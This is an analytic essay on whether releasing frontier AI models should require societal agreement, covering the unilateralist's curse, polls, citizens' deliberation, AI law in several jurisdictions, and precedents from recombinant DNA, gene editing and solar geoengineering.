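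The release does worse on scaling up, because OpenAI planned to wait only days between giving access to the first organisations and giving it to paying customers. OpenAI's willingness to stop is also hard to assess, because it has not named any measurement that would make it stop.

The largest failures concern autonomy. OpenAI published a description of the danger that anyone who looked for it could find, but its safety framework doesn't include approval by a democratic body. Unlike a customer who can cancel a subscription, a hospital and its patients can't withdraw from the risk that attackers may get hold of Astra. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) describes people inside AI companies' ecosystems as having "no exit and no voice". Van de Poel's conditions on withdrawal and influence are meant to provide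 both exit and voice.

Early access has mixed effects on justice. Organisations with early access and good engineers could protect themselves first, while a small hospital might have to wait. The hospital could still benefit if its software suppliers were among the early users. OpenAI can switch off the service after an attack, but that won't make stolen medical records private again.

The release could still be justified. Van de Poel treats his conditions as prima facie duties and warns against using them as a checklist. A developer could argue, for example, that defenders couldn't wait for a legislature to act because attackers would soon have an equally good model. It would then be obliged to present that argument to the public, with evidence.

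Van de Poel's framework also leaves more room for early release than the complaint about guinea pigs suggests. He thinks that trying to foresee everything will miss surprises and may focus attention on dramatic but unlikely scenarios, such as self-replicating nanorobots consuming the planet. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) recounts that air bags injured people, mostly slightly, even though engineers had tested them with dummies of many sizes before their mass introduction around 1990. Engineers then greatly reduced the injuries by studying real accidents. Van de Poel prefers gradual introduction with monitoring and correction, which sounds much like iterative deployment. He differs from OpenAI mainly over who must authorise the experiment and what its subjects are owed.

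### One optimist among ten

Apart from anyone's rights, a shared decision is also desirable because developers can misjudge safety. If several developers have comparable models and each can release alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose ten developers each consider a release that would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. So there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them releases, even if all ten are careful and well-meaning.

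Requiring unanimity has the reverse flaw, because one party's mistake can block a beneficial release. Suppose a release would do more good than harm, but each of the ten parties can veto it and independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. There is then a 65% chance that at least one of them will block it.

Between these extremes, the ten can require some number of approvals. The table shows how often each rule goes wrong under the same assumptions.

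| Approvals required out of ten | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a good release fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can act alone) | 65% | Almost zero |
| 3 | 7% | Almost zero |
| 6 | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 8 | Almost zero | 7% |
| 10 (everyone has a veto) | Almost zero | 65% |

With six approvals required, a harmful release gets through about once in 6,800 cases, and a good one is blocked about once in 600. The best number of approvals depends on the stakes. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, a seventh approval is worth requiring when a harmful release is more than 81 times as bad as the loss of a good one. Nobody knows how often real developers misjudge a release, so these figures are illustrative. But across a wide range of error rates, a pooled decision is more reliable than letting one developer act alone or requiring everyone to agree.

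Averaging developers' estimates of a release's net value can work even better than counting their votes. If the estimates vary independently around the truth in a bell curve, the average of ten varies less than a third as much as a single estimate. If one developer in ten would mistake a harmful release for a beneficial one, the average of ten estimates would come out positive only about once in 40,000 cases.

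A developer can also correct for the curse without a formal vote by taking other people's doubts seriously. Suppose again that good and harmful releases are equally common, and that three equally able developers study the same release. If one thinks it safe and two think it harmful, the odds are nine to one that it is harmful, so the developer who thinks it safe should hold back. In practice the signal is rarely so clear, because a rival may be holding back for reasons unrelated to safety, such as its model not being ready.

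These results depend on the developers making independent errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a billion, but a single fire could destroy them all. Developers may also fail together if they use the same benchmarks, hire the same outside evaluators and have the same commercial reasons to release.

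If all ten developers always made the same judgement, lone action would let a harmful release through 10% of the time, and unanimity would block a good one 10% of the time, compared with 65% for each if they judged independently. But the rule requiring six approvals would also fail 10% of the time, since the other nine opinions would add nothing. Suppose, more realistically, that the ten share one judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. Lone action then lets a harmful release through about 38% of the time. The six-approval rule does so about 5% of the time, though it would almost never do so if the developers always judged independently.

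Adding more developers to the panel does little to correct the errors they share. People with different information and interests can help more. Hansson points out that the chance that experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk for non-experts, and that rational people need not treat experts as infallible. A hospital's security manager gains nothing from an early launch and will probably make different mistakes than a laboratory would. She has a right to a seat because the release imposes a risk on her patients. The arithmetic alone wouldn't give her that right, since a committee of ten companies would do just as well if their errors were independent. The companies should also want her there because she may notice something they have all missed.

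## What would count as societal agreement?

Even if the hospital's security manager should have a say, somebody still has to decide which body she sits on and what question it answers. People who call for agreement before release mean at least six different things by it. The table lists them roughly from strictest to least strict.

| Form of agreement | Who speaks | What they answer | Time needed | How it fails |
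|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | Everyone affected | Do you accept this risk? | No end in sight | One refusal blocks everything |
| Expert consensus | Researchers in the field | Is this safe enough? | Months or years | Many of the experts work for developers |
| Majority opinion | A sample of the public | Should companies wait? | Days | The wording can decide the result |
| Citizens' assembly | Ordinary people who study the issue first | On what terms should companies release such models? | Months | The organiser picks the question and can ignore the answer |
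| Legislation | Elected representatives | What must every developer do? | Often years | Companies lobby, and the rules go out of date |
| Regulator's approval | Officials acting under a law | Does this model meet the standard? | Weeks or months, if there is a deadline | Companies with a stake shape the standard |

Unanimity would stop nearly every release, so the practical choice is among the other five.

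Experts can estimate how much a model would help someone build a weapon, but they have no special authority on whether its benefits are worth that risk. Even when experts agree, their agreement may not tell a developer whether to release a model. A University of Wisconsin-Madison group reports in The Conversation that it interviewed almost 2,200 researchers who had published on AI. About 90% expected AI to have unintended consequences, and 76% did not think society was prepared for its effects. That is close to a consensus, but it could be used to argue either for holding models back or for releasing them early so that society starts preparing.

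Legislatures have the authority that experts lack, but they are slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act came into force in August 2024. A legislature can't pass a law for each model, but it can decide which dangers are unacceptable, perhaps after hearing from a citizens' assembly, and leave a regulator to check each model for those dangers. This seems the most workable form of agreement, because elected representatives make the value judgement and officials can apply it in weeks.

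What counts as societal agreement depends on the regulator. Shapira hosted a debate on this, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, between Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Tegmark wants developers, like drug companies, to measure the harms and benefits of a product and persuade independent experts who have no money at stake. He adds that a nuclear company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

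Ball replies that aircraft regulators check that each part meets a technical standard, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than ask for proof that a plane will never crash. Nobody has a similar list of standards for a system that can do almost anything. He expects an AI regulator to end up with very broad powers, which industries threatened by AI would use to block the technology, for instance by demanding that no model cause job losses. A regulator could fall under the influence of developers, who know the most about the models, or of the businesses that the models would disrupt. A law that limits the regulator to a short list of dangers would reduce the second risk, though Ball doubts that democratic politics would keep the list short.

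### The Superintelligence Statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that combines two of these forms. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". Scientists had set a similar pair of conditions for heritable gene editing in 2015. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, later counted more than 50,000 signatories to the superintelligence statement.

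The prohibition covers development, so it goes further than a rule about release. A company would violate it by building a superintelligence, even if it kept the system for internal use.

The statement sets no threshold for either condition and names no one to decide when developers have met them. Even its signatories read it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the institute that it is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" in Asia Times. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark said that a regulator for AI like the US Food and Drug Administration would be enough, and that the law would not need to define superintelligence. Such a regulator could certify safety but could not provide public support, so his version leaves the second condition unmet.

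A poll the institute released with the statement suggests that the second condition would be hard to meet. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 American adults were "not bought in" to superhuman AI, 16% were bought in, and 16% were ambiguous. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the 64% consisted of 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would accept it once someone had confirmed it could be controlled and made safe.

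If scientists reached a consensus on safety and all of the 34% then changed sides, support would rise from 16% to 50%. If every ambiguous respondent joined them, support would reach 66%, with 30% still opposed on principle. Meeting the first condition could therefore help considerably in meeting the second, but someone would still have to decide whether 50% counts as "strong".

Critics objected mainly to what enforcing the statement would require. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, collects much of the exchange. Ball argued that only a global organisation with essentially unchecked power could stop everyone from building superintelligence, and that such an organisation would be dangerous too. Scott Alexander, a blogger, answered that people can state a shared aim before they have a plan for achieving it. Tegmark compared the statement to early demands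 to ban child labour, which reformers made without first defining "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a campaign, but a developer needs the definitions to know whether it may proceed.

Ball's other objection is harder to answer. He told Tegmark that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe by speculating, and that researchers have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a constrained setting. If the law forbids building it until they agree that it is safe, they may never get the evidence they need to agree. If the law exempts one approved group, that group gets a monopoly. Experiments on weaker systems, which the statement allows, would supply some of the evidence. They would supply more if a superintelligence behaved like the systems before it, which OpenAI's case for gradual release also assumes.

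One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably very few have, and a society that had always demanded both would have lost a great deal. But Russell demands both for powerful AI because its own developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction, a risk nobody attributed to mobile phones.

### What the polls asked

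*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults from a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits by random sampling. Sixty-four per cent said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76% to 54%.

Even larger majorities support checks before release. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found in a survey of 1,690 people that 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky one. Gallup found in 2025 that 72% wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests, while only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77%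 chose getting AI right slowly over advancing fast despite errors, according to The Daily Beast.

Support for a measure depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Some questions offered a choice between two of three policies. "No regulation" would leave all responsibility for illegal activity with users. "Guardrails" would require developers to build safety measures into their most advanced models. The "ban" would outlaw building anything more powerful than existing systems until research proved it would be safe.

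| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% |

A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of these voters chose a ban, and an opponent that 21% did. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That question was easy to agree with because it mentioned no drawbacks and offered no alternative.

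Support for some kind of oversight is much steadier. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares eight ways of asking about it and finds support between 59% and 78%. The lowest figure came from a question about government safety testing whose wording included a warning about too much government influence over private companies. Voters preferred required review before release to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, though only half of those under 35 did. The institute recruited its sample from people who had signed up to online panels, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

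Questions about competition with other countries show a similar effect. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most of the 2,051 adults it surveyed think the country must develop AI faster than China. Many people evidently want both safety and a lead, but respondents to the first poll had to choose. People also distinguish between slowing AI down and stopping it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, while CBS News found that very few people wanted AI stopped completely.

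Campaigners also overstate poll results. Tegmark said of his institute's poll that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% wanted developers to proceed "as quickly as possible". The other 95% include people who were unsure and roughly 11% who would let companies carry on through normal business processes. Bryson Gillette also had respondents read a description of superhuman AI before they answered. It mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, but it also included the claim that many researchers thought AI could go from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks, which may have made some respondents more cautious.

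The same poll is relevant to the complaint that the public knows too little to be asked. Bryson Gillette tested people on what current AI can do. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But people who described their own knowledge as advanced, or who used AI every day, were more open to unrestricted development. Familiarity with AI and accurate knowledge of it seem to move opinion in different directions, which is a problem for the view that people form sound opinions by using the models.

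These polls support a regulator that can block a release more than they support a public vote on each model. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second, and the companies developing it fourth.

### What deliberative exercises asked

Someone answering a poll may have thought about the question for ten seconds. Deliberative exercises give people information and time to argue before they answer, and AI companies have sponsored several.

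In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which participants used an online tool to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, Gardels quotes the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who says this model was less biased in some areas than the one trained on the company's own rules. Public input can thus improve a model, but it did not become Anthropic's regular practice. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution the company published in January 2026, with help from the model and a handful of outside experts.

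OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, paid 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of asking the public what rules AI systems should follow. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025 OpenAI followed it with a project on "collective alignment", in which more than 1,000 people in various countries judged a model's answers. The company compared their judgements with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and revised parts of the spec.

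Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used a more formal design. In Stanford's method, participants answer a questionnaire, read briefing papers, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again, so organisers can see which opinions changed. Meta's first forum, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants, according to Landemore. Participants discussed questions such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Meta reported that most participants in 2023 accepted humanlike chatbots as long as people are informed.

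These exercises all covered how a released model should behave, not whether a company should release it. Cooper (2023), in *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*, had argued that users and other affected people should also deliberate about the contexts in which companies deploy such systems. He pointed out that ChatGPT's feedback form let users do little more than approve or disapprove of a single answer. The Partnership on AI's *Developers and Deployers New to Public Engagement*, a guide for companies, recommends focus groups, advisory boards and listening tours, and lists wider adoption of the technology among the benefits of public engagement.

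Companies have an obvious reason not to ask the public whether to release a model. A developer can rewrite a rule about tone that the public dislikes, but it loses the product if the public rejects the release. A company might also object that ordinary people can't judge a model they have never used, but juries decide cases about surgery and engineering after hearing experts on both sides. An assembly could likewise see safety test results, question the developer and its critics, and hear from a hospital that would have to defend itself against the model's misuse.

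A better objection is that deliberation takes too long. Landemore proposes a worldwide deliberation in three stages. AI systems would first interview huge numbers of people and produce a draft within months. The participants would then correct the draft in online discussions. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global assembly that could ratify or replace it. Even the first stage would take too long to repeat for every model. But her questions are general, such as what people never want AI to do, so the answers could serve as standing conditions for many releases.

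The choice of participants also matters. In one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, but the interviews excluded everyone who doesn't use Claude.

### What the law requires before release

Of the three legal systems considered here, China's comes closest to requiring approval. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, anyone who offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The filing works much like a licence because the regulator must accept it before the provider can launch. The assessment deals largely with the content a service produces, including political content that the state forbids. The rules don't cover models that aren't offered to the public in China. Approval under these rules is weak evidence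 of societal agreement, since the public has little say over the regulator.

The EU doesn't require approval for general-purpose models. Their developers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer or order it to restrict or withdraw a model, but these powers apply mainly after release.

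American state laws require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law requires an official to approve a model before release, although most Americans in the polls favour mandatory review.

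### Whose agreement counts when a release is global?

The polls above covered only Americans, but OpenAI and its rivals release their models to much of the world. Even unanimous agreement among Americans would leave out most of the people who bear the risk.

Requiring every country to agree would bring back the problem of vetoes. Suppose each of the 193 members of the United Nations has only a 1% chance of wrongly judging a good release to be harmful. If they judge independently and each has a veto, the chance that at least one blocks the release is about 86%.

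Letting each country decide works better, at least for hosted services, because a developer can switch a service on in one country and leave it off in another. It also allows for differences in what people value. Landemore expects people in Western countries to put more weight on individual privacy and precaution, and people in Africa and India to care more about development and control over their own data. A country that badly lacks doctors might reasonably accept a medical chatbot that a richer country refuses.

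But a country that keeps a model out can still be affected by it, because fraudsters elsewhere can use it on people there. If even one country permits an open-weight release, the model becomes available everywhere, because anyone can copy the files. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies to governments as well as companies.

Each country can decide how AI is used locally, but dangers that cross borders need common standards. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% of American voters supported working with other countries on such standards and 26% opposed it, after reading that an agreement might slow the United States down while China carried on. Until governments agree on standards, a developer's home country effectively decides for people who can't vote there.

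## What happened in other fields that asked for agreement first?

Biologists and climate researchers have also worked on technologies whose effects cross borders. Some of them sought agreement before going ahead. The results were very different in recombinant DNA, heritable gene editing and solar geoengineering. In the last two fields, others went ahead without seeking agreement, so we can compare the two approaches.

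### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered organism, such as a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, could escape from a laboratory and infect people. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll raised the concern in a letter after a research conference in June 1973, and in April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg led a National Academy of Sciences committee to consider it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the committee recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an international meeting, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

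In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped invent the technique, so the request applied to their own research. The moratorium had no legal force, but researchers appear to have kept to it.

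About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the danger. Riskier work would need a more secure laboratory and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside it, and scientists would not attempt the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines along these lines, which bound the researchers it funded. It relaxed them in later years, as research continued without the feared outbreaks.

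The process took just under two years, from the letter to the guidelines. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) stated that the techniques had no practical application yet. The delay therefore did little harm, since no laboratory had a medicine ready that patients were waiting for.

The Asilomar agreement was a consensus among experts. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes the plan as a meeting of "involved scientists from throughout the world" to discuss biohazards. That plan left aside whether society wanted genetic engineering at all. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the moratorium.

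In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a panel of residents to study them. After months of hearing evidence, the panel advised letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed early in 1977. Given about half a year to study the subject, the residents largely endorsed what the scientists had proposed.

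Asilomar is the best precedent for seeking agreement first, but it was an easy case because the hazards proved smaller than many had feared and nobody had to give up a profitable product. It is hard to know whether the scientists' restraint would have lasted if a rival could have made a fortune by ignoring it.

### Heritable gene editing

Forty years later, Berg and David Baltimore, another Asilomar organiser, helped write a stricter condition. By then biologists had CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Editing a patient's blood cells changes only that patient, but a child born from an edited embryo may pass the changes on to their own children.

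In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, and Baltimore chaired the organising committee. *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), the committee's statement, called it irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". One of the committee's concerns was that edited genes would be hard to remove from the human population and would not stay in one country.

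The committee didn't define consensus or name anyone to decide when society had reached it. It asked the academies to create an international forum that would include patients, faith leaders and the general public, but it left regulation to each country. Only two of the committee's 12 members worked in philosophy or law. *Human gene editing is a social and political matter*, an article from a watchdog group called the Center for Genetics and Society, argued that scientists could not settle the question alone.

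About six months after the summit, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, began organising a secret project to produce babies who could resist HIV. According to *Making sense of it all*, investigators in Guangdong province found that he had deliberately evaded supervision and recruited eight couples with forged ethical review papers. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so his team had other people take the couples' blood tests.

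In November 2018, just before the second international summit on human genome editing, in Hong Kong, He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twin girls. "Society will decide what to do next," he said, according to Taipei Times (2018). He was making the argument for releasing first, though he had hidden the work from everyone who could have stopped it.

The Harvard geneticist George Church defended the goal of preventing HIV, but most reactions were hostile. According to Inquirer's *Worries, questions grow on claim of gene-edited babies*, the summit's leader called the experiment irresponsible and said it showed that scientists had failed to regulate themselves. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reported that the case involved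 three babies, one more than he had first announced.

The court convicted him of illegal medical practice, under an article of the criminal law that prohibits treating people without a licence. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes obvious gaps in the Chinese rules at the time, which legislators then began to fill. A new Civil Code, in force from January 2021, made research on human genes and embryos subject to national rules and ethical limits. According to *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China*, an amendment to the criminal law in March 2021 made it a crime to violate the ethical norms of gene editing. The amendment took effect about 27 months after the announcement, which is fast for a legislature.

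Two days after the announcement, the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) condemned the experiment but no longer required broad societal consensus. Its criteria included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and "attention to societal effects". The organisers expected public acceptance to vary between jurisdictions, and said it was time to define a "translational pathway", a set of steps towards clinical trials.

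The third summit's committee was more cautious, calling heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" in the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023). Its minimum conditions were reasonable safety and efficacy, legal approval, and rigorous oversight during development and testing. Existing institutions could apply these conditions, whereas nobody could apply the one the organisers had set a little over seven years earlier. The committee still considered public debate important, but a country could meet the new conditions through its legislature and regulators while many of its citizens disagreed.

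The public debate did broaden. At the fourth summit, in Boston in May 2025, fewer than half of the presentations were scientific, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns*. The organisers called for a charter on emerging technologies and human dignity. Three gene and cell therapy organisations were more specific and called for a global 10-year moratorium, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*.

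In 2026 the pressure came from better technology and from investors. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports that 70 countries have laws against heritable editing, but that researchers can now edit embryos with unprecedented precision. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that tests gene editors on cells from donated embryos. The company hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift the ban on American regulators considering trials. It has a commercial interest in edited embryos, but is asking first because it has no legal alternative in the United States.

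Waiting has a downside here too. One of the company's donors and investors, Nicole Ezra, lost most of her large intestine at 13 to an inherited condition, and she wants children who don't have it. If researchers can make editing safe, the ban will deny some families a treatment. It may also send them abroad. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who served on the second summit's committee, told NPR she fears "genome-editing tourism".

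### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. In an experiment called SCoPEx, the Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch wanted to release a small quantity of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. Harvard set up an external advisory committee for the experiment in 2019, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*.

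The team planned a 2021 flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test its equipment. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in northern Scandinavia and north-west Russia, campaigned against the flight, and the Swedish Space Corporation called it off. Kahn and Levien of The Harvard Crimson reported that the Council then demanded an end to the whole project. Late in 2023 the researchers told the advisory committee that they intended to suspend it. Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024, before the experiment had ever flown. Frumkin and Peng noted in The Crimson that the idea was then ten years old.

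The Saami Council objected to research that might lead to technology for manipulating the atmosphere, so a smaller dose of particles would not have satisfied it. A request to run one small experiment had become a dispute about the whole field. Similarly, a developer could ask the public about one chatbot and get an answer about superintelligence. The public would have some reason to answer that way, because a series of small approvals can lead to a technology that nobody would have approved at the start.

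The project also had no one with the authority to consent to it. Harvard's committee could advise Harvard, but it couldn't consent for the Saami or for Sweden. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), written by several of the committee's members, argues that standardised or centralised rules, set in advance, can lessen such tensions.

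In 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, released two weather balloons containing less than 10 grams of sulphur dioxide in Baja California, Mexico, without asking anyone first. He told The Jakarta Post (2023) that he didn't know what had happened to them, so he learned almost nothing about the atmosphere from the launch. His company, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to pay for more launches.

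Mexico said a US startup's solar geoengineering launch had violated its sovereignty. In January 2023, less than a month after the news broke, it announced a ban on similar experiments, according to Popular Science's *Mexico bans solar geoengineering tests after US startup’s unsanctioned ‘science project’*. Landymore's *Mexico Bans Startup From Future Solar Geoengineering Experiments* quotes this reaction: "I expected and hoped for dialogue."

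The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later described Mexico's announced ban as a statement of what the country planned to do, and knew of no country that had explicitly banned deploying solar geoengineering. In April 2025 the agency demanded information from Make Sunsets. According to the EPA's *Government Action*, Congress has passed no law solely about solar geoengineering, so officials had to review whether they could stop the company's balloons. By May 2025 Make Sunsets had reported releasing about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide, roughly ten thousand times as much as it had released in Mexico.

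Other governments have become stricter. Florida and Tennessee have banned weather modification, and in April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering (Church, 2026, *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*). But Make Sunsets was still selling credits in December 2026. It gained 36 customers in November and estimated that it had enough cash for another 13 months, according to Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026).

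### Did acting first bring the response the actor wanted?

Governments responded faster when people acted first. Guangdong's investigators reported their findings eight weeks after He Jiankui's announcement, and Mexico responded in less than a month. SCoPEx spent years under an advisory committee without prompting any government decision. These cases are good evidence that institutions respond more readily to events than to proposals.

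But neither man got the response he wanted. He Jiankui hoped others would follow his example, but China made it easier to prosecute anyone who did. Iseman hoped to start a conversation, but the response was a prohibition, which his company survived. A developer who releases a model to start a public debate can't control the outcome, and people alarmed by the model may well ask for a ban.

A strict response is a failure for a developer that wanted acceptance, but one that sincerely wanted binding rules might welcome it. A strict response can also hurt people who asked for agreement first. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who helped organise the first two gene-editing summits, told NPR that he fears Origin Genomics will rush, make a mistake and set back the field. Likewise, a ban provoked by two careless balloon launches would stop a careful experiment.

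Asking first had mixed results. Biologists got workable rules in 1976 because NIH could turn the scientists' agreement into conditions on its grants. The consensus condition of 2015 had no such backing, so it couldn't stop a determined researcher, though it gave others a clear standard for condemning him. The SCoPEx team got neither permission to run its experiment nor any data from it. These results seem to have depended less on how widely each group consulted than on whether an institution could approve the work and enforce limits on it.

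### Where AI differs

Eleven scientists could speak for much of their field in 1974, and its key people could fit in one conference centre. Frontier AI developers are also few enough that gathering them would be easy, but agreement would be harder because they are commercial rivals and answer to different governments. Open-weight release then gives anyone who downloads the model the same choices as its developer.

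Commercial pressure is much stronger in AI. Biologists at Asilomar gave up some months of research, whereas an AI company that waits gives up revenue and may lose customers to a competitor. No single funder supports all the developers, so nobody can impose conditions on them through grants, as NIH did with biologists. A regulator would need legal powers to impose such conditions.

Popularity also protects a released model. He Jiankui had no customers to defend him, and Make Sunsets has very few. A government that tried to withdraw ChatGPT would face opposition from its hundreds of millions of users, much as cities that tried to restrict Uber faced opposition from its passengers. The swift punishments in other fields are therefore a poor guide to how firmly governments would respond to a popular AI product.

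AI also moves faster. Three years passed between the conference where scientists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA and the NIH guidelines, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time. A separate process like Asilomar for each model would always finish too late, so an agreement would need standing conditions that also cover future models, which Landemore's assemblies could set.

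The largest difference is that AI models are easier to copy. A doctor who wanted to repeat He Jiankui's experiment would need embryos, a clinic and willing parents, and each new balloon needs more gas. These requirements limit how fast one person's decision can spread, and they give the authorities something to find. Someone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes and pass them to thousands of people, who don't need the skill or money it took to train the model.

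## How do the stakes and reversibility change the choice?

A developer can switch off a hosted model if evidence emerges that it is dangerous, but can't recall a model's weights once thousands of people have them. In the 1970s, economists studying wilderness and roads worked out how much keeping a decision open is worth.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that permanently destroys a natural area. A landowner who waits a year can still build, but can't restore the wilderness after building. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such development to some extent. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes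 with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

Both papers describe what economists now call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and the decision-maker may be able to learn more while waiting.

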